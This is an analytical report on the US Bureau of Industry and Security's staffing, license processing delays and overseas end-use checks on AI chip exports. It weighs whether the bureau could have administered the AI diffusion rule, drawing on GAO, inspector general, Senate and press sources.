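Not all of the 218 positions in Export Administration are available for licensing. The office also writes the regulations, assesses new technologies for possible controls, surveys companies in the defense industry, and helps the government review foreign investments for security risks. It runs the system that lets the military and other agencies put their orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, and it is responsible for American compliance with the inspection and reporting requirements of weapons treaties.

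One of these duties, investigating whether imports threaten national security, has grown quickly. Export Administration conducts these investigations under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports found to be a threat. President Trump has used the law to impose tariffs on steel, aluminum, copper, cars, trucks, lumber, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors. In its 2026 request, the bureau described the number of investigations as "far more than ever in the Department's history". It also planned a new process for extending the steel and aluminum tariffs to more products made from those metals, in which it would rule on requests from companies.

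For 2027 the administration wants $20 million and 40 positions for this tariff work. That is more money than it wants for the 38 engineers, and two more positions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the tariff investigations as one reason for the increase.

An investigation into imported drones and a license application for AI chips may need different staff. The investigation requires analysts who know an industry and its supply chains, while the application requires engineers who know the chips and licensing officers who know the rules. But both go through the same managers, and the tariff program has to share Export Administration's budget until Congress approves separate money for it. If the bureau had taken on the diffusion rule in May 2025, it would have done so just as the tariff work was expanding.

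### Departures in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Marine Link carried a report, *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*, in which two unnamed sources said the bureau had pushed out experts and lost staff through buyouts and resignations.

*Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Transport Topics, gives the fullest account. It cites data from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, showing that the whole bureau's headcount had fallen by 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. The article separately reports that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in Export Administration, one part of the bureau, had left. Bloomberg's reporters based that second figure on LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website, and interviews with people familiar with the changes.

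The first figure is more reliable because it implies a starting headcount of about 532, which nearly matches GAO's count of 585 positions less 52 vacancies, or 533. The bureau therefore probably had about 430 employees in the spring of 2026, about three-quarters of the number of positions it had funding for in 2024. The second figure is rougher because the 218 were positions rather than people, and a count of departures does not show how many of the departed employees the bureau has replaced.

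A third figure of about 20 percent covers the whole Department of Commerce, which also includes the Census Bureau, the Patent and Trademark Office and the weather service. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff and that this had contributed to delays at BIS. She took the figure from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), and it is close to the bureau's own figure only by coincidence. Warren evidently had no official number for BIS, since the first question in her letter was how many employees had left it since January 20, 2025.

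GAO found in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that headcount fell at every major federal agency in 2025, and by more than 10 percent at most of them. The administration was cutting the whole government, so the losses at BIS are weak evidence that it wanted to cut export controls in particular.

A large share of the people who left BIS had never worked on export controls. Bloomberg reported that about half of the roughly 85 people in the communications technology office had left. If none of them had been replaced, those departures, about 42 people, would make up two-fifths of the bureau's total loss. The 19 percent figure therefore includes people who worked on Chinese components in cars, not on chip licensing.

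For the diffusion rule, who left Export Administration matters more than how many left. At least 15 licensing officers had left, as had the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once, and a few senior officials were each filling two roles. Nine of the senior people who left had been at the bureau for at least ten years. The International Policy Office, which worked on policy for particular countries and on export controls with allies, had no staff. That office would have been an obvious choice to help negotiate security assurances with governments that wanted larger quotas under the diffusion rule.

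The bureau would also have been short of people to fix the rule's drafting problems. Jacob Feldgoise, a data analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg that the cuts had reduced the bureau's capacity to write and revise rules as well as to process licenses. A new licensing officer can learn to follow guidance in a few months, but writing that guidance usually takes people who know how earlier rules went wrong.

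A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and had not wanted to change how they worked. The person also said the bureau aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, which would have roughly restored the total. But most of the new money was for enforcement, so many of the new employees would presumably have been agents rather than licensing staff.

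Most of these departures also came after companies were due to start complying with the diffusion rule. They are good evidence about the bureau in 2026, but weaker evidence about whether it could have done the job in January 2025, when it had about 530 people. An administration that wanted the rule to work might also have kept more of the people who left.

### How many people would have been enough?

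People who think the bureau is too small often compare its size with the trade it oversees. Gregory Allen, an export control specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Bloomberg that the bureau was a relatively small agency vetting trillions of dollars of economic activity, and that not investing in it was "penny-wise and pound-foolish." Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve the full $215 million increase for 2027.

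The bureau may well need more people, but its total budget doesn't show whether it does. Most exports need no license, so the value of trade is a poor guide to the number of applications. The budget also covers the communications technology office and the tariff investigators. The same total could make the bureau look in good shape, because it doubled while the licensing arm gained only one position.

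To work out how many people an office needs, a manager has to know what tasks it does, how often it does them and how long each takes. BIS gave GAO figures for how often it did its tasks, but not for how long they took. The figures show that Export Administration processed 53 percent more license applications in 2023 than in 2013 and added two and a half times as many names to the list of restricted foreign companies. But it handled 34 percent fewer requests to classify products and 84 percent fewer requests to settle which agency controls an item.

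The number of items in Export Administration's listed work grew by about 35 percent, from 33,969 to 45,710, but some items take much more work than others. Adding a company to the restricted list takes evidence and agreement among several departments, while a routine classification may take an engineer an hour. If the growth was mostly in slow tasks, the same number of people had far more work, but better software might have handled the increase if it was mostly in simple applications.

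The bureau once had this information. In 2016 it completed a workload assessment that covered the time each activity took, and it based a five-year staffing plan on the results. GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and officials could not say whether anyone had used it since then, because the employees who had worked on it had left. The assessment also predated the first controls on AI chips by six years.

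In 2021 the consulting firm Deloitte estimated the workload of the future communications technology office, but not of Export Administration or Export Enforcement. In March 2024 a policy office in the Commerce Department assessed the bureau's staffing needs. The bureau told GAO that the assessment came from a staffing model, but when GAO asked for the underlying analysis, the material it received did not include the model. GAO left the numbers out of its audit because the bureau considered them too preliminary.

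BIS generally planned its workforce one year at a time, through its budget requests. Officials told GAO that unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning further ahead, and that they often cut their requests substantially to fit legal limits on spending. They provided no analysis of how they chose the number of positions to request. GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, and Commerce agreed.

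A request for 830 or 1,077 positions therefore reflects what officials thought they could get rather than what the bureau needed, and in 2026 they thought they could get much more than before. Kessler testified that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which taken literally means at least 30,000 positions. He was asking for 669. He was obviously speaking loosely, but with a workload model the bureau could have given Congress an estimate of the staff it needed.

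The diffusion rule shows how much the missing information matters. BIS expected 800 more submissions from companies. If an official works about 1,800 hours a year and each submission takes ten hours to review, the bureau would need four or five more people, and it could probably have found them within Export Administration. If each submission takes a hundred hours, because officials have to trace the owners of a data center and assess its security plans, the bureau would need 44 more people, which is more than a fifth of Export Administration's staff at the end of fiscal 2024. Both review times are plausible for some of the submissions.

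## How quickly could the bureau decide license applications?

The bureau took an average of 38 days to process a license application in fiscal 2023 and 62 days in calendar 2025. Both averages are within the legal limit of 90 days, but many exporters report waits of six months or more. If the bureau was slow because it had too few people, it would have struggled with the diffusion rule's extra applications, but the delays are much weaker evidence of its capacity if its leaders chose to hold applications back.

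### From filing to decision

*Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) export regulations sets the time limits for processing applications. Suppose an American supplier applies for a license to send 20,000 H100s to the first of the three hypothetical Polish buyers. The 90 days start when BIS registers the application in its electronic system, and weekends count. If BIS returns the application because of errors it could not resolve, and the supplier files again, the count starts over.

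In the first nine days, a licensing officer checks that the supplier has classified the chips correctly and asks for any missing documents. The officer can then approve the application, move to deny it, or refer it to other departments. BIS is supposed to avoid referrals where it can, and a department can waive its review of whole types of application. Defense and State probably would not have waived review for AI chips, because the diffusion rule required licenses for reasons of regional stability, one of the main concerns of both departments.

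Each department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must cite legal grounds. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. On paper, a short-staffed office at Defense that misses the deadline would therefore lose its chance to object, but would not hold up the license.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to BIS's Operating Committee. All four departments sit on the committee, and its chair decides. A department that still objects can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President.

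| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from the other departments | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Vote of the Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

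The stages add up to exactly 90 days, so a dispute can go all the way to the President within the limit. Hardly any go that far. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases that year, less than 2 percent of all applications, and 45 of them went higher. An undisputed application should be ready for a decision by day 39. The 38-day average in 2023 was therefore about what the schedule allows, while 62 days is longer than it allows for most disputed cases.

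BIS can pause the time limit while the applicant answers questions, while an official makes a pre-license check, or while the State Department asks a foreign government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. The third Polish buyer, whose order exceeded what remained of Poland's quota, would have needed its government to give security assurances. If BIS had also paused the limit while the governments negotiated those assurances, the buyer could have waited a year without the bureau missing its deadline.

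Refusing an application takes more steps than approving it. BIS has to write to the applicant with its reasons and allow 20 days for a reply, and the denial usually becomes final 45 days after the letter. The applicant can then appeal. In fiscal 2023, BIS denied only 580 applications, or 2 percent, approved 85 percent and returned the rest without action. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have routinely refused applications for any country that had filled its quota, and would have had to send a letter for each refusal.

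### What the other departments could see

GAO found that BIS did not give Defense, Energy and State easy access to the information they need to judge a buyer. BIS works on applications in its own unclassified system and refers them to the departments through USXPORTS, a classified system that belongs to the Defense Department. It keeps many supporting documents on a separate classified website. When the departments disagree, it sends further material by classified email.

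BIS's background reports on foreign companies assess how risky a buyer or middleman is, and would probably be the most useful documents for judging the buyer of a large computing cluster. BIS stores them on the classified website and does not upload them to USXPORTS. Only a few people at Defense and Energy had access to the site, and getting access for others took time. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes did not know a report existed.

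Some reviewers got around this by recommending denial to start the dispute process, in which BIS had to share more of what it knew. Some of the 614 cases before the Operating Committee may therefore have been started to get information, and each took up the time of four departments.

BIS also produced such information for only 629 applications in fiscal 2023, or about one in 60. Most applications that year probably did not need it, but under the diffusion rule officials would have had to establish who ultimately owned the buyer for almost any large order. If each of the 800 extra submissions that BIS expected had needed such a background check, the unit that assembles this information would have had to more than double its output.

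GAO also looked at license conditions, which the reviewing departments write to reduce a particular risk. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It told GAO that the conditions on three repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that the conditions on the other two concerned items or uses not in the application. BIS cited a 2014 memorandum on standard conditions, but Defense officials replied that the memorandum did not let BIS act alone.

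BIS removed conditions from only seven licenses, and its reasons were unremarkable. It is more worrying that Defense learned of the changes by accident, when its staff searched old licenses for precedents. Conditions would have mattered more under the diffusion rule because they would have been the simplest way to learn about unused licenses. In 2023, BIS agreed to send disagreements over conditions to the dispute process instead of removing the conditions itself, but GAO pointed out that the seven licenses had already been through that process.

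Hiring more licensing officers would not fix these problems. BIS told GAO that letting documents pass from its own system into USXPORTS would help, and that Defense would have to make some of the changes. BIS asked for $3.5 million to begin modernizing its technology in 2025, but Congress kept its funding flat that year. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to share all relevant information, consult before changing conditions and agree on new written guidance.

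### Volumes and processing times

The bureau's published figures switch from fiscal to calendar years after 2023. The most recent are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

| Period | Applications processed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | 24,782 | Not stated |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | Not stated | 60 days |
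| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

Almost all of the slowdown since 2023 happened before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The time to decide an application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Critics of the current leadership tend to leave this out. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026), from the US-China Business council, which represents American companies that trade with China, compares 2025 with 2023 and doesn't mention 2024. Senator Warren does the same in the July letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. Both use the annual report that contains the 2024 figure.

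The 2024 figure needs some caution because it comes from the new administration, which has an interest in showing that nothing got worse after it took over. Warren was still asking for a separate annual report on 2024. BIS did not break down the figure or explain the increase. The new chip controls of October 2023 may have brought in more difficult applications, or the bureau may have fallen behind.

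If the figure is right, it is the most relevant one for the diffusion rule, because it describes the bureau when it wrote the rule and had nearly all its staff and leaders who wanted the rule to work. The average application was already taking over 50 percent longer than in fiscal 2023.

The bureau showed other signs of strain before 2025. Exporters can ask BIS how the control list classifies a product, and the regulations give the bureau 14 days to answer. It took an average of 201 days in fiscal 2023, according to that year's annual report. That is so high that it could be a misprint for 20.1, but even 20.1 days would have been over the limit. The bureau also had little practice with validated end users, whose applications it planned to decide in as little as 30 days under the diffusion rule. It had 12 such users at the end of fiscal 2023, and 11 were in China.

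The overall averages are a poor guide to how long a chip application would take. About half of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for military equipment, firearms and spacecraft items once on the State Department's munitions list. An application to send aircraft parts to Japan is usually much easier to judge than one to send a computing cluster to an unfamiliar company. Applications for China took about 77 days in 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, according to testimony by Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, quoted in the South China Morning Post.

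The averages also leave out applications that are still waiting. If the bureau receives 100 applications, decides 90 of them in 40 days each and leaves the other ten pending, its average is 40 days. If it later decides those ten after 300 days each, the average rises to 66. So BIS could report an average of 62 days for 2025 while some companies had been waiting since January. The legal limit applies to each application, and an average does not show how many exceeded it.

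### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

Sources told Bloomberg for an April 2026 investigation that, soon after taking office, the new administration told licensing officers to suspend all license processing. The pause lasted for months and was in effect in March 2025. Bloomberg also examined photos of a licensing officer's written procedures that supported this account.

The administration lifted and reimposed a pause several times, according to trade press reports. At a public advisory committee meeting in June 2025, one exporter told Tim Mooney, the bureau's acting head of regulatory policy, that they had not "seen a license come out since January." A Microsoft trade lawyer said the process had "basically ground to a halt." Mooney replied that licenses were moving but that some were taking "a little bit longer", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for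 AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times*.

Mooney also acknowledged delays in advisory opinions, the written answers to exporters' questions about the rules, and he singled out questions about advanced computing as difficult. The regulations allow 30 days for an advisory opinion. Exporters would have needed many of these opinions under the diffusion rule because its preamble and regulatory text often conflicted.

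A Reuters report published in Marine Link in August 2025 described thousands of applications in limbo. Having thousands pending is not in itself alarming, because in fiscal 2023 the bureau processed about 104 applications a day and took 38 days over each, which implies about 4,000 pending on an ordinary day. An unnamed American official quoted in the report made a stronger claim, that the backlog was the lengthiest in more than three decades. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, write that processing times, rather than the backlog, are at their highest in more than 30 years, but their source is the same Reuters report.

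Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of licenses processed fell by about 25 percent in 2025, and a third said that applications fell by 15 percent. If both figures are right, the bureau processed about 40,700 applications in 2024. If it also kept up with new filings that year, it received about 34,600 in 2025 and processed 30,500, which would have added about 4,000 to the backlog, or roughly seven weeks of work at the 2025 pace.

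Two surveys of exporters found much longer waits than the official average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed technology companies between January and March 2026. In its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within the legal limit. The US-China Business Council ran its survey in July, and Zheng reports that 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. In Michigan Public's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), Sean Stein, the council's president, also described cases more than a year old.

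Each survey had 31 respondents, and both drew on companies with reason to complain. About two-thirds of those in the CSIS survey were in the semiconductor industry, and industry associations distributed the questionnaire. The council's members sell to China, which has long been one of the slower destinations. A company can also have one license pending for a year and fifty others that were approved in a month. The surveys are good evidence that some sensitive applications have waited far beyond the legal limit, but they can't show how common such waits are across all 30,500 applications.

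### AI chips

Licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice the overall average for fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics. The 76-day figure comes from data that the semiconductor industry's trade association collected from its members, and it covers older chips as well as advanced ones. A person familiar with the bureau's operations objected that chips bound for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, these were unusually difficult cases, and the comparison exaggerates the slowdown.

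Nvidia's H20, a chip that BIS restricted in 2025, is a clearer case of delay. Nvidia announced on July 14 that the government had assured it of licenses to sell the chip in China, and Lutnick confirmed that sales would go ahead. At the end of the month, Reuters' sources said that BIS had issued none, with billions of dollars of orders waiting. A shortage of licensing officers probably doesn't explain the delay, because the applications concerned one familiar product from one company and a cabinet secretary had publicly backed the sales.

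BIS later licensed sales of the more powerful H200 to China. Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licenses, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a think tank that opposes the sales. Counting chips against a quota by license, as the diffusion rule did, would have far overstated how many were delivered.

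BIS lists technology agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among its achievements for 2025, and says they ensure that the two countries can invest in American chips under strong security conditions. Its annual report does not give how many chips it licensed to either country or how long that took. In July 2026, Warren wrote that BIS had changed the Emirates' status under the regulations and given G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, access to advanced chips without a license. That change would reduce the number of applications in the queue, so average processing times could improve even if staff worked no faster.

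### Why did it slow down?

Most of the departures from the licensing staff came too late to explain the increase to 60 days in 2024, but the delays may still reflect a shortage of staff. Respondents to the CSIS survey described long waits before BIS assigned anyone to their applications, and a lack of staff who understood semiconductors. CSIS concluded that the delays were consistent with limited capacity and recommended hiring more officers.

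The administration says it took a stricter approach because the bureau used to approve too much. Kessler told Congress that licenses had been "rubber-stamped, even for sensitive technologies", and he and his colleagues ended the practice, according to the bureau's annual report. The bureau says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that the government considers a security risk. Most of those licenses were for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The bureau granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025, a drop of about 96 percent in the annual rate.

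That shows a change of policy, but a stricter policy isn't necessarily slower. BIS could refuse a Huawei application in a week. Delays come either from examining applications more closely or from leaving them undecided. Closer examination takes more hours per application, so it requires more staff, and examining buyers in some 150 quota countries would have required even more. An application left untouched while the White House negotiates with Beijing takes almost no staff time.

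At least some China applications seem to have been in the second group. Several respondents told CSIS that BIS appeared to be holding them at the final approval stage until its leaders gave policy guidance. By then the licensing officer and the other departments would have done most of their work. Companies that listed China as a main market reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, though there were only seven of those. Even 135 days is well over the limit, so a hold on China applications cannot fully explain the delays.

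Another possible cause is that too many decisions went through one person. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did, and that Lutnick often demanded the final word. When companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him. The person familiar with the bureau's operations denied the account of Lutnick's role and said tighter control had not caused a backlog.

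Under Secretary Kessler's review of license applications could have delayed decisions. The bureau processed about 120 applications per working day in 2025, so spending three minutes on each would take him six hours a day. Hiring more licensing officers would only get the files to him sooner. He has an electronic system to speed up these checks and probably looks at most files briefly or not at all, but if files waited a few days for his review, all the applications behind them would still be delayed.

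BIS and the person familiar with its operations also point to the government shutdown, which lasted 43 days in the last quarter of 2025. If all work stopped and applications otherwise took 60 days, the shutdown would have delayed pending applications by 43 days and those filed while it lasted by about half that on average. Averaged over all the year's applications, the delay would be roughly ten days. The shutdown could account for the whole increase from 60 to 62 days, and without it 2025 might have been slightly faster than 2024. It cannot explain the complaints from the first half of the year, and delays caused by a shutdown do not indicate whether an agency has enough staff when it is open.

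BIS responds that it processed applications "expeditiously" in 2025, in an average time "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark". It has not published the share of applications decided within 90 days. At a staff meeting in February 2026, Kessler reportedly said that there was no pause and that the agency's statistics showed no change in how many licenses it issued, and some of the audience groaned. The person familiar with operations disputed that account too.

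Based on the timing, I think staff shortages or harder applications probably caused much of the increase in 2024, while deliberate choices caused the worst delays of 2025 and 2026.

The pause was ordered, and the H20 licenses were held up pending a political decision. Staff losses probably lengthened the delays, especially for chips, but the published figures are not detailed enough to show by how much.

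Congress has considered requiring better data on license applications. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, describes a bill introduced by Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican. The bill's text would require BIS to report applications by status, including those "on hold without action", those with another department and those that a licensing officer had already signed off. If most of the old applications had already been signed off, hiring more officers would do little good. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would also require average and median processing times for each destination country.

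The regulation that replaced the diffusion rule in November 2026 has given the bureau more to decide. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centers that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19 (by February 17, 2027) or face future export restrictions. An operator that applied on the first day would get its answer in time only if the bureau decided within its legal time limit.

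## Could the bureau check where the chips had gone?

An export license states where a buyer has promised to install its chips. The bureau usually has to send someone to find out whether they are there. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, on goods of every kind, and about a dozen officials posted abroad did most of them. Checking a useful sample of large AI data centers would have taken a small part of that capacity. Tracking small orders to server rooms in some 150 countries would have been much harder, and a visit to any site reveals little about who is using the chips over the internet.

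### How an end-use check works

The fullest account of the procedure is in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General.

A check starts when an export compliance specialist in Export Enforcement searches shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes which ones to check. If a supervisor agrees, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and tries to get the invoice, shipping papers and photographs of the goods from the exporter. An export control officer, a BIS enforcement official posted at an American embassy or consulate, then arranges the visit with the host government and goes to the site.

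The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A favorable rating means the buyer is using the goods as the license and the regulations allow. An unfavorable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to someone else. If the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or had no office at its address, the rating is unverified.

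After an unfavorable check, the specialist is supposed to open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, so that licensing staff examine its next application more closely. After an unverified check, the specialist should add the company to the watch list and consider nominating it for the public Unverified List. Exporters cannot use license exceptions to ship to a company on the Unverified List. Under the diffusion rule, listing a company would have kept it from receiving small orders without a license.

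BIS also relies on people who are not export control officers. It can send a "Sentinel" team of two special agents from the United States to a country that no officer covers, and it sometimes asks the Commerce Department's trade promotion staff to make checks. In a review of firearms exports, GAO noted that these employees might introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. BIS had not given them guidance on keeping the two jobs separate.

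American officials have no right to enter a building in another country, so every check needs the host government's permission and the company's cooperation. BIS has some leverage over both. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes a policy under which BIS may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent checks. The penalty falls on companies that may have had no say, but it gives governments that want their companies to keep buying American technology a reason to cooperate.

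### What a visitor can establish

To check on the first Polish buyer's 20,000 H100s, BIS would have had to send an officer from another country, because it had none in Poland. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, the officer would have had to find 2,500 servers. A visit could have established that the building existed, that it held roughly the right number of servers, and that their serial numbers matched the supplier's records.

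Serial numbers help the bureau locate servers only if the labels are on the right machines. In a smuggling case brought in March 2026, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers and used a hair dryer to move labels from one box to another, according to Fortune (2026). The real servers had allegedly gone to China. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the preparations came before a Commerce Department post-shipment verification in December 2025. The replicas did not work, so an officer would probably have exposed them by picking a few and asking the operator to switch them on. However, the officer would need to know what a working server should display, and servers in a warehouse may have no power.

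Advance notice makes this kind of deception easier. BIS could give less notice, but a government that has to approve each visit may not agree to surprise visits.

A check after delivery also shows only where the chips are on the day of the inspection. If the Polish buyer had passed inspection in March and sold 5,000 chips in April, BIS would have had no reason to return unless it received a report or a tip, or the chips transmitted their location.

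Remote use is harder to detect. A server looks the same whether a Polish hospital or a Chinese company is renting it. To tell them apart, an officer would need the operator's customer records and a way to confirm who was behind each account, which is closer to a financial audit than to an inspection. BIS has left much of this work to the companies that own the chips. When it opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, it required the buyer to have export compliance procedures that include customer screening, according to the bureau's *News and Updates*.

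Ownership can also matter more than location. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a license. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) infers from the guidance that American firms had been making such sales without one. An officer visiting such a subsidiary in Malaysia might have found every server in place and rated the check favorable, unless someone had first identified its parent company.

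### How many checks the bureau makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,033 end-use checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023. The inspector general found 2,988 in the bureau's case system for fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, which is consistent with the 2023 figure. The bureau made just over 1,440 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,840 in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

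These totals cover everything the bureau controls, including aircraft parts and firearms. The bureau does not publish a separate count for AI chips, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its 2025 checks were on chips.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks, or 3 percent, took place before licensing, about one for every 565 license applications. The bureau would probably have needed more of them under the diffusion rule, because a license used up part of a country's quota whether or not the buyer was genuine. But if the buyer had not yet built its data center, an officer could have confirmed little more than that the company and the site existed.

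Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks in 2025. If there were 12 officers all year, each made about 135 checks, or between two and three a week. They also advise embassies, meet exporters and work with foreign governments, so they had little time for long inspections. Checking a shipment of machine parts may take an hour, but properly counting the chips at a large data center could take days.

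The inspector general points out that BIS checks fewer than 1 percent of the items exported each year. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. BIS is right that this is a poor measure. The share of sites with licensed AI chips that someone has visited would be more useful, but BIS has not published it.

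### Officers abroad

Published counts of the bureau's overseas staff range from 11 to 25, partly because they use different categories.

| Date | Number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 11, plus an analyst in Canada | Export control officers |
| June 2025 | 12 | Officers overseas |
| July 2026 | 25 | Enforcement officials stationed overseas |
| 2027 request | 65 | Enforcement officials stationed overseas |

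The first two counts almost certainly refer to the same team. In its 2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed 12 officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. The person in Ottawa appears to be the analyst. Under Secretary Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted to raise the number from 12 to 30, Axios reported.

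Congress gave the bureau less than Kessler had asked for, and a year later he testified that the 2027 budget would increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. That increase of 40 matches the number of new export control officers listed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, so he seems to have been counting the same kind of official under a broader name. But he gave the figure of 25 alongside the unit's 299 funded positions, so some of the 25 may have been jobs the bureau had yet to fill.

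In June 2026, a month before that testimony, Kamlager-Dove (2026) proposed amending a House bill to require at least 30 officers, and a director to ensure that they covered every region. The proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, stated that dozens of countries had no assigned officer.

Singapore was the only one of the ten posts in Southeast Asia, which appears from the smuggling case and the November 2026 regulation to be a main route for chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *ECO* page for the Singapore office lists eight countries: Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand. It does not list Cambodia or Laos. BIS does not state how many officers work in Singapore, but with 11 officers spread over nine posts, no post could have had more than three. So in 2025 one to three people were responsible for checks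 across most of Southeast Asia, as well as Australia and New Zealand.

Washington has asked governments in the region for help. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said American officials wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and make sure that servers reached the right data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025). Malaysian inspectors can visit far more often than an officer based in Singapore, and they don't need a foreign government's permission. But Malaysia wants to attract data centers, so its officials may be less eager to find problems in them.

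### What the Senate found

Two investigations of the bureau's checks on goods going to Russia offer the best evidence of how it handles a sudden increase in such checks. The first is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The subcommittee's Democratic staff, working for Senator Richard Blumenthal, spent 15 months investigating how American semiconductors kept turning up in Russian weapons. They reviewed thousands of pages from BIS and four chipmakers, and questioned current and former officials.

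They concluded that BIS had too little money to make enough checks. It made 1,304 checks on possible diversion to Russia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, across 48 countries. Only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia, although the four companies' combined exports to those two countries had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. By 2023, the companies' exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level.

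The Sentinel teams were supposed to fill such gaps. A team can make 25 to 30 checks in a week, but the program has no budget line of its own. Officials told the staff that a country outside any officer's area could expect a visit only once every two or three years.

The subcommittee's explanation for the gap in Armenia and Georgia is only partly convincing. Two agents on a one-week trip could have made five times as many checks as BIS made in Armenia in two years, and an agency with a budget of $191 million could have afforded the airfares. BIS probably also sent its teams to places it considered more urgent, or noticed the change in trade too late.

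The staff did not publish a formal response from BIS, but officials agreed in a June 2024 briefing that they could and would make significantly more checks if they had more officers. In December the bureau pointed out to the staff that a fifth of the Russia checks had been Sentinel work and that nine of the 48 countries were outside any officer's area. The staff blamed BIS as well as Congress, criticizing the bureau for not using the powers it already had.

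The diffusion rule would have had the same coverage problem. Its quotas covered about 150 countries, roughly twice as many as BIS visited for any reason in 2025. Many of those countries would have bought few chips, but smugglers can choose where to set up a company, and a country that inspectors reach every third year is attractive to them. An officer trying to establish whether a data center in Malaysia had a Chinese parent would also often have needed to read Chinese company records. The staff cite a House committee report in which a former official recalled that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin.

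### What the inspector general found

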